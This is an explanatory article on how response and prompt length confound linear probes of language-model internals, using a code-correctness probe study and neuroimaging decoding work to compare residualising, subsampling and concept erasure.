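# Controlling for response length when probing the internals of language models

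## How response length enters a probe's score

A probe is a small statistical model that researchers train to predict a property of a text from a language model's internals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it contains an invented fact, or which kind of reasoning it uses. A good probe could flag a wrong answer before anyone relies on it, and it would be evidence that the language model contains information about its own errors. Both applications depend on what information the probe uses. Wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, and a language model's internals encode length, so a probe can score well on correctness while detecting little besides length. Controlling for response length means measuring how much of the score remains after removing the effect of length.

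A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Response length is the number of tokens the model generates, and prompt length is the number it receives. At each of its layers, the model computes a vector of numbers for every token. These vectors are its activations, which many papers call hidden states. For example, Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model, has 28 layers, and each vector in Llama-2-13B contains 5,120 numbers.

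A linear probe multiplies each number in such a vector by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the activation vector, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training sets w and b using labelled examples and leaves the language model unchanged. Researchers like linear probes because such a simple formula can compute little by itself, so its success suggests that the information was already in the activations in an easily readable form. A response has one vector per token at each layer, but most probes of whole responses need a single vector, so researchers first average the vectors, sum them, take the largest values or keep only the last token's. This step is called token aggregation.

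The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if three correct responses score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.3, there are six pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. The correct response scores higher in four of them (0.9 is higher than both incorrect scores, while 0.6 and 0.4 are higher only than 0.3), so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67.

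Now suppose that the correct responses have 200, 300 and 900 tokens and the incorrect ones 700 and 1,500. A length-only baseline that always ranks the shorter response higher gets five of the six pairs right, an AUROC of 0.83, without using any activations. If a probe also reached 0.83 on these responses, its score would be no evidence that it detects anything besides length. When the pairs mix responses to different problems, as in many evaluations, the result is a pooled AUROC, which also reflects differences between the problems.

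### Activations carry length

The most direct evidence comes from *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026), which trained linear probes to predict length. The study used three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B) and seven sets of prompts, ranging from counting exercises to mathematics and long reasoning. One probe used only the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict the total length of the response. The study compared this probe with the best constant guess, the median length in the test data. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, the average error for Llama was 42.3 tokens with the probe and 58.7 with the constant guess. Across the natural-language datasets, the probe's error was between 0.57 and 0.88 times that of the constant guess.

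No predictor that sees only the prompt could do much better than the probe, because Llama's responses to the same question vary in length. Merzouk and colleagues drew ten responses per problem and found that a typical response was about 35 tokens from the median of the others. A regression on the prompt's length and words recovered about half of the probe's improvement over the constant guess, so part of the probe's success does not require an internal estimate of response length.

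Their other probe read the activations at every token of the response and predicted how many tokens remained. It beat the constant guess in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. In 13 of them it also beat, by more than a token, a countdown from the estimate made at the end of the prompt, so the activations gain further information about length during the response. When the researchers shuffled the training targets, the same kind of probe did hardly better than the constant guess.

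The estimate can also go up. In responses by a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the word "Wait" often marks the point where the model retracts a step. At 55 such points, the predicted remainder rose by 72.8 tokens on average, while at comparable positions elsewhere it fell by 0.7. The comparison did not hold the word itself fixed, so the rise does not establish that the model revised its expectations. A probe that had only learned that "Wait" precedes long remainders would produce the same rise.

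Merzouk and colleagues added the probe's direction to Llama's activations at layer 24 while it solved GSM8K problems. Mean response length ranged from 155 to 283 tokens depending on the sign and strength of the addition, compared with 227 without it. They chose the layer and the range of strengths after trying three layers, and results at the other two were erratic. They did not test a random direction for comparison. Adding the direction can therefore change length, but it is unknown whether the model normally uses it.

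Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, had models summarise sentences and predicted from the activations how many tokens the model had written so far. A small neural network explained up to 99 percent of the variance in this count from the output of the second layer's attention mechanism, which combines information across tokens. Multiplying a few of the units most closely tied to length made the summaries shorter or longer, although in models with a newer attention design this worked only after further training. The count measures position in the output, which equals the final length when a probe reads the last token.

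Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, could decode the final length of Qwen2.5-7B's responses from the last generated token as early as layer 2. At the first generated token, the signal was negligible in the early layers and appeared around layer 10. They used only 100 prompts, and each prompt stated a target length, so the first-token result may partly reflect the instruction. Other early predictions of length may also partly reflect the prompt. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) points out that in a parity task the length of the reasoning is roughly proportional to the length of the input, which a probe can pick up even if the model has no plan. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also predicts length early, using the activations of the question to predict the number of reasoning tokens in models trained to reason at length before answering.

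A linear probe can recover response length from a model's activations even before the response begins. This may be because the model plans the length or because the prompt makes it predictable, but the difference hardly matters for a correctness probe. In both cases, reading the activations early does not prevent length from affecting the probe's score.

### Why labels go with length

Length can distort a probe's score when correct and incorrect responses differ in length, as they usually do. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, compared the two across six mathematics benchmarks and found that longer responses were more likely to be wrong, most clearly beyond 10,000 tokens. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), incorrect responses to MATH, a set of competition problems, averaged more than 6,000 tokens and correct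 ones fewer than 3,000, for both models tested. *Medmarks* (2026) finds that reasoning models also generally use more tokens on the medical questions they get wrong.

Problem difficulty can explain only part of the length gap between correct and incorrect responses. Harder problems take more steps and offer more chances to fail, but the gap persists when the problem stays the same. *ShorterBetter* (2025) sampled ten responses to each of 150 mathematics problems and kept the problems with both correct and incorrect responses. On the same problem, incorrect responses were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for a larger one. Something that varies between attempts, such as a wrong turn and the efforts to recover from it, must also lengthen responses.

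Token limits also make long responses more likely to be marked wrong. Researchers cap the number of tokens a model may generate, and a response that hits the cap before stating an answer counts as wrong. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a cap of 4,096 tokens cut off 90 percent of a small model's responses to hard logic puzzles and 25 percent of its responses to easy ones. Hochlehnert and colleagues used a cap of 32,000 tokens and found that responses close to it were almost always wrong. Among responses that ended well before the cap, longer ones were also wrong more often, so truncation explains only part of the link between length and errors.

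Merzouk and colleagues discarded truncated responses because their full lengths were unknown. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, this removed under half a percent of Llama's GSM8K responses but 31 to 37.5 percent of responses to long reasoning problems, so the results on the long reasoning problems describe only responses that finished within the limit.

Style can also make the classes differ in length. If the examples with a property come from a terse source and the examples without it from a wordy one, length separates the classes whatever the property is. These differences can be large. For example, in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained a model to write in a plainer style, and its median response length fell from roughly 740 tokens to 77.

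But a correlation with length does not by itself discredit a score. If wrong answers are longer, any score that tracks correctness will correlate with length to some degree. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tests for this effect in a confidence score taken from the first token of short factual answers. On the question set PopQA, the score's correlation with answer length was between -0.13 and -0.16 for three models, and shrank to between -0.02 and -0.04 after removing the effect of correctness. On another set, TriviaQA, two of the three models still had correlations of -0.17 and -0.18 after the same adjustment. The score therefore had almost no dependence on length on PopQA but depended on it somewhat on TriviaQA, which the raw correlations alone would not have shown.

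### Confounder, mediator, collider

Whether a researcher should remove length depends on how it comes to be related to the activations and the label. Statisticians distinguish three cases.

Response length can be a **confounder**, a common cause of two variables, when a probe reads the last token of each response under a tight token limit. Length affects both the activations, which encode the token's position, and the label, because long responses get cut off and marked wrong. The probe can then predict errors from length alone, so controlling for length removes a spurious part of its score. Problem difficulty is another common cause, of long responses and of errors. In that case length is only a proxy for difficulty, and adjusting for length removes the effect of difficulty only to the extent that the two are correlated.

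A **mediator** is a step on the causal path from one variable to another. Response length is a mediator when confusion causes a model to keep writing until it reaches the length limit, and the model fails because it reached the limit. A probe that detects the confusion has found a real cause of the error, but a regression that subtracts length will remove part of that signal.

Han encountered this problem in a study that involved no probes. Training for the plainer style had also reduced, by about 22 percentage points, how often the model volunteered the risk warnings expected in investment advice. Short responses leave less room for warnings, so Han first ran a regression with length as a control, and the estimated effect of the training changed sign. Han discarded this result because the training itself had changed the length. Han then instructed both the original and the retrained model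 to write to set lengths. The gap between them was 3 to 5 points at 400 and 800 characters and indistinguishable from zero at 100 and 200. Han concludes that length is enough to reproduce most of the gap but does not call it the mediator. Han also acknowledges that no check at the time confirmed which model had produced the disclosure responses.

A **collider** is a common effect of two variables. When length is a collider, controlling for it can create a relation between those variables that did not exist. Imagine 400 responses, half written in a thorough style and half containing a slip in the reasoning. The two properties are independent, so each of the four combinations occurs 100 times. A response is long if it is thorough, contains a slip, or both, and is otherwise short. Across all 400 responses, thoroughness predicts slips no better than chance (AUROC 0.5). Among the 300 long ones,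 every response that is not thorough contains a slip, compared with half of the thorough ones. Within that group, a probe that detects only thoroughness reaches an AUROC of 0.75 for identifying responses without a slip.

Selecting examples by an outcome, such as by dropping truncated responses, can mislead in the same way. Han also counted stereotyped answers to ambiguous social questions, where the right response is to abstain. Further safety training cut these answers from 1,397 to 535, but their share of all the questions the model did answer rose from about 86 to 93 percent because the training removed other answers at an even higher rate.

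The same regression on length therefore removes a false signal if length is a confounder, discards a true one if it is a mediator, and may create a false one if it is a collider. Correlations between activations, length and labels cannot show which case applies. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* leaves open whether models write more because they recognise a harder problem or whether the extra writing itself introduces errors. Activations at the end of the prompt are computed before the response, so the response's length cannot have caused them and cannot be their confounder in the strict sense, although prompt length and difficulty can be.

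Researchers have three main ways of controlling for length. The first is residualising, which means predicting the activations from length by regression and keeping only the residuals, as *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) does with prompt length. The second is to compare responses of similar length, either by discarding examples until the classes have the same distribution of lengths (matching) or by comparing the classes within narrow length bands (stratified comparison). The third is within-problem comparison, where each response is compared only with other attempts at the same problem. This holds difficulty fixed, but the attempts can still differ in length.

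## Code correctness: subtracting prompt length from the activations

Residualising keeps every example in the dataset and needs only ordinary regression. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Signals in LLM Hidden States*, applied it to a probe that predicts whether a language model's code will work before the model writes it. The model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which is small and open, with 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each activation vector. It attempted 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark with easy, medium and hard tasks. An attempt counted as correct if the code passed the task's unit tests. In the current version of the study, 178 first attempts passed and 266 failed.

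Di Cicco recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, which gives one vector per task, so there is no need to aggregate across tokens. The possible confounder at that point is prompt length, because harder tasks in LiveCodeBench tend to have longer descriptions. A probe that detected only description length would still predict many failures.

### The procedure

In each of 50 rounds, Di Cicco split the tasks at random into a training fold of 80 percent (about 355 tasks) and a test fold of 20 percent (about 89), with the same share of passes in both. Residualising then takes four steps:

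1. For each of the 2,560 dimensions, fit a least-squares regression on the training fold that predicts the dimension's value from the number of prompt tokens.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual value in both folds, using the training-fold regression for both.
3. Train a new probe on the residuals of the training fold.
4. Measure the AUROC of this probe on the residuals of the test fold.

For dimension j, the subtraction is

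h̃ⱼ = hⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼL), where bⱼ = Cov(hⱼ, L) / Var(L)

Here L is the prompt length, aⱼ and bⱼ are the intercept and slope of the regression, and h̃ⱼ is the residual. Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and Var is the variance, which measures how spread out one quantity is.

Suppose three training prompts have 200, 400 and 600 tokens, and one dimension has the values 1, 3 and 2. The regression line rises by 0.0025 per token and predicts 1.5, 2 and 2.5, which leaves residuals of -0.5, 1 and -0.5. These residuals have no linear trend with length. If a test prompt has 800 tokens and a value of 4, the same line predicts 3 and the residual is 1. Fitting the line on all the tasks would let the test fold influence the training data.

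The probe is a logistic regression, which is linear and converts its score into a probability. Before training it, Di Cicco rescaled the activation dimensions to the same spread and reduced them to the combinations that hold 95 percent of the variance. Di Cicco then selected the layer and the penalty on large weights by cross-validation within the training fold. In an earlier version of the study, which considered the last eight layers, the selected layer was 29 or 30 in 49 of the 50 rounds.

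### The result

The two versions of the study report different scores. The current version lets the model generate up to 1,024 tokens per attempt, up from 768 in the earlier one.

| AUROC on held-out tasks | Current version | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on raw activations | 0.881 | 0.931 |
| Probe on residualised activations | 0.842 | 0.911 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.657 | 0.754 |

In the current version, the residualised probe beats prompt length by 0.185. Di Cicco also considered whether the length-only baseline was too weak, since a logistic regression on one number can only rank tasks from short to long or from long to short. The earlier version tested three more flexible models that used only the number of prompt tokens. A random forest reached 0.735, gradient boosting 0.736 and a small neural network 0.753, compared with 0.754 for the logistic regression. Flexible models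 can lose accuracy by fitting noise when there are so few tasks, but the results show no sign of a strong curved relation that the logistic regression missed.

Prompt length alone therefore cannot account for the residualised probe's score. The margin is also far larger than the uncertainty intervals in the earlier version, which range from ±0.008 to ±0.014. But those intervals describe how the average varies over random splits of the same 444 tasks, so they understate the uncertainty about new tasks.

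### What the subtraction guarantees

The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem explains why removing length from the activations controls for it. Economists once disagreed over whether to remove time trends from their data before running a regression or to include time as a variable in the regression. Ragnar Frisch and Frederick Waugh proved in 1933 that both methods give the same coefficients, and Michael Lovell extended the result to other variables in 1963.

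Applied to a probe, the theorem concerns two least-squares regressions of the label y, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

- with length as an extra predictor: y = α + βL + γ · h + error
- with residualised activations only: y = α′ + γ′ · h̃ + error

The theorem states that γ = γ′, meaning that the weights on the residualised activations equal the weights the original activations would receive in a regression that also included length. Ding (2020), in *The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors*, stresses that this is a fact of linear algebra and needs no assumptions about how the data arose. The usual statement also residualises the label, but *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that only residualising the predictors is essential. Di Cicco's procedure accordingly leaves the pass and fail labels unchanged.

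The theorem does not apply exactly to Di Cicco's probe, because logistic regression does not minimise squared error and the penalty on large weights also breaks the equality. With 2,560 dimensions and 355 training tasks, infinitely many sets of least-squares weights fit the training data equally well, so without the compression step there would be no single γ to compare. The theorem gives the rationale for the procedure, but how well the probe works can only be measured on the test fold.

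Even where the theorem holds, it does not make tasks with different prompts comparable the way an experiment would. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) warns that linear algebra by itself cannot hold a variable constant. To hold prompt length constant, an experimenter would rewrite the task descriptions to the same length and run the model again, whereas residualising subtracts a straight-line fit on prompt length from the original activations.

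### Projection and LEACE

Subtracting the predictions of a regression on length is one of several ways to erase length from activations. Another is to project out a direction that corresponds to length, which sets every vector's component along that direction to the same value. The result depends on the direction. Projecting out c, the vector of covariances between each dimension and length, leaves every dimension with zero covariance with length. The weight vector of a probe trained to predict length is a more obvious choice, but projecting it out generally leaves some covariance, because correlations between dimensions make it point in a different direction from c.

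Zero covariance is the right target for linear methods. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that no linear predictor of a variable can beat a constant guess if and only if every activation dimension has zero covariance with that variable. For categories, such as parts of speech, this holds under every convex measure of error, including the usual training objectives for linear probes. For a continuous variable such as length, it holds for squared error. The least-squares weights for predicting length are the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix multiplied by c, so if c is zero, the weights are zero and the prediction is constant.

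Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), finds the linear transformation that achieves zero covariance while changing the activations as little as possible. For a single variable, its formula reduces to a close relative of residualising:

- residualising: h − c (L − L̄) / Var(L)
- LEACE: h − c (L̂ − L̄) / Var(L̂)

L̄ is the average length and L̂ is the best linear prediction of length from the activations. Residualising requires the true length of every example, including those in the test fold, while LEACE uses predicted lengths and requires true ones only for fitting. Belrose and colleagues also show that when the true length is available, taking the regression residual (shifted to preserve the average) is the smallest change to the activations that brings their covariance with length to zero. Di Cicco's choice to residualise was therefore a good one for prompt length, which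 is known as soon as the prompt exists. The same method could not be used for response length with a probe that reads the end of the prompt, because that length is not yet known.

An example from Belrose and colleagues shows how projection can remove more than length. In it, length L is either +1 or -1, one dimension holds an unrelated signal s, also +1 or -1, and another holds s + L. Only the second dimension covaries with length, so projection sets it to zero and discards its copy of s along with the length. Residualising and LEACE both subtract L and leave s in place. The average squared change to the activations is 2 for projection and 1 for the other two methods.

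Repeated projection can be much more destructive. Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with iterative nullspace projection, an older method that repeatedly trains a probe and projects out what it uses, by removing information about 18 parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of the older method removed 360, and a classifier could still identify parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. If a researcher applied the older method to length and the correctness probe then failed, the cause might be the loss of hundreds of unrelated dimensions.

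All these guarantees hold for the data used to fit the transformation, but in a test fold the covariance with length is usually small, not exactly zero. LEACE would be especially prone to this problem in Di Cicco's study because 2,560 dimensions can fit the lengths of 355 training prompts perfectly, whatever the true relation, and such a fit would be unreliable for new prompts.

### What linear removal leaves

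A regression on length removes a straight-line relation and leaves any curved one. Imagine five prompts and a dimension whose value is the square of standardised length, that is, of the distance from the average length in standard deviations:

| Prompt tokens | Standardised length | Its square | After residualising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | -1.41 | 2 | 1 |
| 200 | -0.71 | 0.5 | -0.5 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 | -1 |
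| 400 | 0.71 | 0.5 | -0.5 |
| 500 | 1.41 | 2 | 1 |

The dimension falls and then rises by the same amount as prompts get longer, so the regression line is flat. The regression subtracts only the average, which is 1, and leaves the pattern unchanged. If the model passes the three tasks of medium length and fails the shortest and the longest, a linear probe on this one dimension separates passes from failures perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The probe uses only length, even though the dimension's covariance with length is exactly zero. If a few very long prompts skewed the lengths, the regression would remove part of the pattern, but the remainder would still be a function of length.

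Flexible length-only baselines estimate how well any function of length can predict the label, and so the highest score a probe could get from length alone. They do not test for the length information left in the activations. In the example above, such a baseline would also reach 1, which would expose the problem. In Di Cicco's study, the baselines stayed well below the residualised probe, so the probe must also use something other than length, but part of its score could still come from a nonlinear trace of length. A researcher could look for that trace by training a nonlinear model to predict prompt length from the residualised activations. Adding the square of length and other nonlinear terms to the regression would remove more of it.

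Linear methods can also still detect length among tasks with the same outcome after it has been erased. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this for a pair of two-valued variables. If the erased variable is associated with the label, and the erased data still contain a linear signal of the label, then the erased variable stays linearly readable within at least one label class. They confirmed the effect with four image models and 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities. In all four models, an attribute that LEACE had erased from the whole dataset remained detectable among images with the same value of the other attribute.

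The same reasoning extends to prompt length. The covariance between a probe's score and length is the sum of two parts:

Cov(score, L) = average covariance within the classes + covariance between the class averages

After residualising, the covariance between score and prompt length is zero on the training fold. This covariance is the sum of a part within outcomes and a part between outcomes. Suppose that passing tasks have shorter prompts and, as intended, higher scores. The part between outcomes is then negative, so the part within outcomes must be positive to cancel it. This means that among tasks with the same outcome, those with longer prompts get higher scores on average. Someone who used the residualised score to choose among tasks that are all likely to fail would therefore tend to favour those with longer prompts.

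### Why the fall of 0.039 is not length's share

Residualising lowered the AUROC in the current version from 0.881 to 0.842. Length and the rest of the activations contain overlapping information about the label, and AUROC provides no rule for dividing the overlap, so the share of the raw probe's success attributed to length depends on how it is calculated. The fall of 0.039 is about 10 percent of the raw probe's 0.381 above chance, but prompt length alone scores 0.157 above chance, which is about 41 percent of the same total.

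Prompt length predicted the outcome better in the earlier version of the study than in the later one (0.754 against 0.657), but removing it from the activations reduced the probe's performance less (0.020 against 0.039). If the drop measured how much length contributed, we would expect it to be larger in the earlier version.

The fall in accuracy can overstate the probe's dependence on length. Suppose one dimension measures task difficulty exactly and is related to prompt length only through difficulty. If difficulty and prompt length are correlated at 0.8, the regression predicts much of this dimension from length and subtracts it. The residual's correlation with difficulty is only 0.6, down from 1. A probe on this dimension would lose accuracy even though it had never used length itself.

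The fall can also understate how much the original probe depended on length. If the activations contain both prompt length and another signal that predicts failure equally well, the raw probe might put all its weight on length. After residualising, the retrained probe can use the other signal and score almost as well. This can happen because step 3 of the procedure measures how well a new probe performs without the linear effect of length, which may not reflect how much the original probe relied on it.

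In the earlier version, Di Cicco also used residualising on a different question, whether a model's activations shift differently when it succeeds in repairing its own code. When a first attempt failed, the model received its code and the error output and tried again. Di Cicco subtracted the activations before the first attempt from those before the second, and compared the average shift for 128 successful repairs with that for 108 failed ones. The two averages differed by 9.76 in magnitude, compared with a mean of 3.64 when Di Cicco shuffled the labels, and none of the 1,000 shuffles produced a difference as large as the real one. But three measurable features of the repair context also differed between successful and failed repairs, and residualising on them removed nearly the whole effect. Di Cicco concludes that the shift reflects the context and is not evidence of a separate internal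 signal that the model has understood the repair.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the fact that the effect nearly disappears is as ambiguous as the small fall in the correctness probe's performance. Some errors are easier to fix than others. If the model detects from the context that an error is fixable, residualising on the context removes that information along with any accidental difference.

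Di Cicco residualised only on features that differed between the groups, arguing that subtracting the others would artificially weaken the signal. But under least squares, subtracting a feature whose average is the same in both groups does not change the difference between the groups, because residualising changes that difference by the regression slope times the difference in the feature's average.

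### Response length and the token limit

The study controls for prompt length but not response length. Merzouk and colleagues found that, in other models, activations at the end of the prompt already carry a linear estimate of response length. Subtracting a regression on prompt length removes only the part of this estimate that varies linearly with prompt length. A short description can call for a long program, and the residualised activations may still contain information about that program's length.

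The limit of 1,024 tokens cuts off longer programs, so the correctness label depends partly on response length. A probe that detects that a response will be long therefore predicts real failures in this study, but it might do much worse with a higher limit.

In the earlier version, this may have affected 138 of the 444 first attempts (31 percent), which reached the limit of 768 tokens and all failed. In 47 of those tasks, all five of the model's attempts reached the limit. Di Cicco attributes all 138 cases to repetitive, broken code, which a higher limit would not necessarily have fixed. The analysis of repairs excluded them, but the correctness probe was trained and tested on all 444 tasks.

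Comparing the versions suggests that the token limit affected the labels. The counts in the earlier version imply that 374 first attempts failed with a limit of 768 tokens, while 266 failed with a limit of 1,024. All three AUROC values also fell, including the one for prompt length alone, which would happen if truncation had caused some of the most predictable failures. The versions may differ in other ways, so the limit may not explain the whole change.

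Residualising on response length would not solve this problem. The length is unknown when the probe reads the activations, and where truncation causes the failure, length is a mediator, so removing it discards a true cause. LEACE could remove the information that linearly predicts response length without needing the actual length at test time, but it would also remove any sign of difficulty that covaries with length. Raising the limit until almost every response ends on its own would stop truncation from determining which attempts count as failures.

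## Sex and brain size in brain scans: a test of regression against subsampling

Di Cicco fitted the regression on prompt length to the training fold alone. Neuroscientists have tested the effect of fitting such a regression to all the data at once, because they face the same kind of confounding with brain scans. They train classifiers on the scans to predict, for example, what a person is looking at or whether the person has a disease, and call this decoding.

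*How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2018) compared three ways of controlling for brain size when predicting a person's sex from brain structure. The volume inside the skull is about 15 percent larger in men than in women on average, so a classifier can predict sex from overall brain size alone, and its success would not be evidence that particular regions differ. The study was published in *NeuroImage* in 2019, but the numbers below come from the 2018 preprint.

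The sample had 122 women and 95 men. One set of images measured grey matter at 412,473 points in the brain, called voxels. Another measured how water diffuses along the white-matter tracts, at 128,340 voxels. The data therefore had far more dimensions than examples, as is common with probes. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. Snoek and colleagues divided the people into ten folds and tested the classifier on each fold after training it on the other nine. They measured performance with the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Its chance level in this study was 0.5.

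Brain size correlated with sex at 0.59 when estimated from grey matter and at 0.65 when estimated from white matter. Brain size alone predicted sex with F1 scores of 0.81 and 0.78, respectively. Predictions from the full scans scored up to about 0.85 without controlling for brain size, so most of their success could have come from brain size.

Snoek and colleagues reject the simple remedy of giving the classifier brain size as an additional input. By the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, this can control the voxels' weights for brain size, but the combined model's accuracy would still include whatever brain size contributes, so it would not measure how well the rest of the scan predicts sex.

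### Subsampling drops the hard cases

One method they tested was discarding people until sex and brain size were no longer significantly correlated (p above 0.1). This left 117 of the 217 people for the grey-matter analysis and 131 for the white-matter analysis. The classifier's score often rose, especially for grey matter, although it should have fallen because the classifier had fewer examples to learn from and could no longer use brain size.

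To find out why, Snoek and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial datasets and examined the one where subsampling raised accuracy most, from 0.589 to 0.801. The classifier misclassified 20 percent of the examples that subsampling had kept and 75 percent of those it had dropped. They had deliberately chosen an extreme case, but in the real scans, too, the classifier did significantly better on the people that subsampling had kept. Snoek and colleagues conclude that subsampling makes scores too high because it tends to drop examples that are hard to classify.

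A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose 80 of 100 men have large brains and 20 have small ones, while 20 of 100 women have large brains and 80 have small ones. One voxel has a value of 2 in men with small brains, -2 in women with large brains and 0 in everyone else. A classifier that uses this voxel correctly classifies the 40 people with nonzero values and can only guess for the other 160, so its expected accuracy is 60 percent. Balancing the sample leaves 20 people in each of the four combinations of sex and brain size. The classifier still correctly classifies the 40 people with nonzero values but now has to guess for only 40 others, so its expected accuracy rises to 75 percent.

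The 75 percent score overstates how well the voxel predicts sex in the original sample, but it is correct for a population where sex and brain size are unrelated. Snoek and colleagues treat the poor results on the dropped people as evidence of bias. In this example, the classifier also does worse on the dropped people (50 percent) than on the people who were kept (75 percent), even though the voxel has a real relation to sex that does not depend on brain size. Their comparison therefore shows that a score from a balanced subsample does not apply to the full sample, but not that brain size still contributes to that score.

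### Regression on the whole dataset can push scores below chance

Snoek and colleagues also regressed brain size out of every voxel. When they fitted the regression to all 217 people before dividing them into folds, the scores fell significantly below chance in all the white-matter analyses and some of the grey-matter ones. A score reliably below chance means the relation the classifier learns in the training folds is reversed in the test fold.

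The regression itself can cause this reversal. For example, two women might have the same small brain size and two men the same large one, with voxel values of 1 and 3 in the women and 4 and 8 in the men. Because brain size takes only two values, the regression predicts each group's average, 2 for the women and 6 for the men. The residuals are -1 and 1 for the women and -2 and 2 for the men, so both groups average zero.

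Now hold out one person at a time and assign that person to the sex with the closer average among the remaining three:

| Person held out | Residual | Average of own sex | Average of other sex | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | -1 | 1 | 0 | Man |
| Woman 2 | 1 | -1 | 0 | Man |
| Man 1 | -2 | 2 | 0 | Woman |
| Man 2 | 2 | -2 | 0 | Woman |

Every prediction is wrong. Since each group's residuals add up to zero, removing a person with a positive residual leaves the rest of the group with a negative average, and vice versa. The held-out person is therefore always closer to the other group's average. The same happens in larger groups, where the remaining n − 1 people average −x/(n − 1) if the held-out person's residual is x.

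A weaker form of the effect remains with real confounds, which only partly determine the label. In random data, each feature has a small accidental correlation with the label. Regressing the confound out of the features across the whole dataset multiplies these correlations by about √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between confound and label. They shrink to 76 percent of their usual size when r is 0.65, as for white matter, but only to 95 percent when r is 0.3. When the correlation in the whole dataset is unusually close to zero, a positive correlation in the training folds tends to come with a negative one in the test fold.

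Snoek and colleagues confirmed this with simulations. In 500 random datasets with 100 examples and 200 features each, accuracy was lower when the features' correlations with the label were less spread out. They then added a confound and removed it by regression on the whole dataset. Accuracy fell as the number of features and the confound's correlation with the label increased, reaching zero with 1,000 features and a perfect correlation. More features make the effect worse because the classifier adds up many slight reversals. In another simulation with five features, regression on the whole dataset worked well, so a test with so few features would not have revealed the fault.

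The bias can lead researchers to conclude that a confound fully explains a result. Snoek and colleagues suspect this happened in a 2013 study in which Todd and colleagues decoded which rule a person was following. After they regressed out reaction time across the whole dataset, they could no longer decode the rule. A year later, Woolgar and colleagues controlled for reaction time at an earlier stage, while estimating brain activity from the raw signal, and could still decode rules in many parts of the brain.

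### Fitting the regression inside the training fold

The solution is to fit the regression on the training folds only, as Di Cicco did, and refit it for each split. In the example above, suppose the woman with a value of 3 is held out. The training data then contain one woman with a value of 1 and two men with an average of 6. Subtracting these averages leaves both groups at zero in the training data, so the classifier has nothing to learn and can only guess. This is the right result, because sex and brain size coincide completely among these four people and no analysis could separate them.

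With this version, accuracy on the random data was at chance for every number of features and every strength of the confound. Accuracy on the real scans was about 0.70, significantly above chance in every analysis. This matched what Snoek and colleagues had expected, which was a lower score than without control, but not one below chance. The simulations are stronger evidence for the method than this match, since nobody knows the correct score for the real scans.

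The residualised scans predict sex less well than brain size alone, which scored 0.78 and 0.81, but in Di Cicco's study the residualised probe clearly beat prompt length alone. The test of whether some independent information remains is whether the residualised predictor beats chance, as the scans did. It doesn't have to beat the confound, since a weaker predictor can still add information to it.

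The preprint calls regression inside the training fold the only method that appropriately controls for confounds. The abstract of the journal version, *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (2019), says only that it "appears to" do so among the methods tested.

Other neuroscientists have used the procedure to control for a length confound. *Family lexicon* studied brain responses to the names of people and places, some personally familiar to the participants. The researchers could not match the personally familiar names for length, so they regressed name length out of the brain data, fitting the regression on the training set of each split.

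### Confound leakage

Regressing out a confound can cause problems even when the regression is fitted inside the training fold. *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) found that subtracting a linear regression on a confound can add information about the confound to the features. A nonlinear classifier can then use this information and score higher than it did before the correction.

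One way this happens involves features with few possible values. Suppose a feature is always 0 or 1, and the confound is whether a person has depression. The feature's average is 0.50 among people without depression and 0.52 among people with it. Subtracting the averages turns the two original values into four:

| Original value | Without depression | With depression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | -0.50 | -0.52 |
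| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The feature carried almost no information about depression before the correction, but now its exact value identifies each person's group. A decision tree, which classifies examples by a series of thresholds, can separate the four values and so recover depression perfectly. This raises the tree's accuracy if depression is related to the diagnosis it should predict. A linear classifier gives the corrected feature little or no weight, because the two groups now have the same average. Fitting the regression on the training fold does not remove this information, because researchers subtract the same two averages from the test data according to each person's depression status.

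Leakage can also occur when features have skewed or otherwise non-normal distributions. For example, the values in one group may form two peaks, while those in the other form a single narrow peak. Subtracting the averages can move the narrow peak into the gap between the other two. The groups then overlap less, and a classifier with several thresholds can separate them.

Hamdan and colleagues showed the danger with speech recordings from 126 people, some of whom had attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). A random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicted the diagnosis from 6,016 features of speech with an AUROC of 0.71. After they regressed out age, sex, education and a depression score, the AUROC rose to 0.86. Regressing out only the depression score, which correlated with the diagnosis at 0.61, raised it to 0.91.

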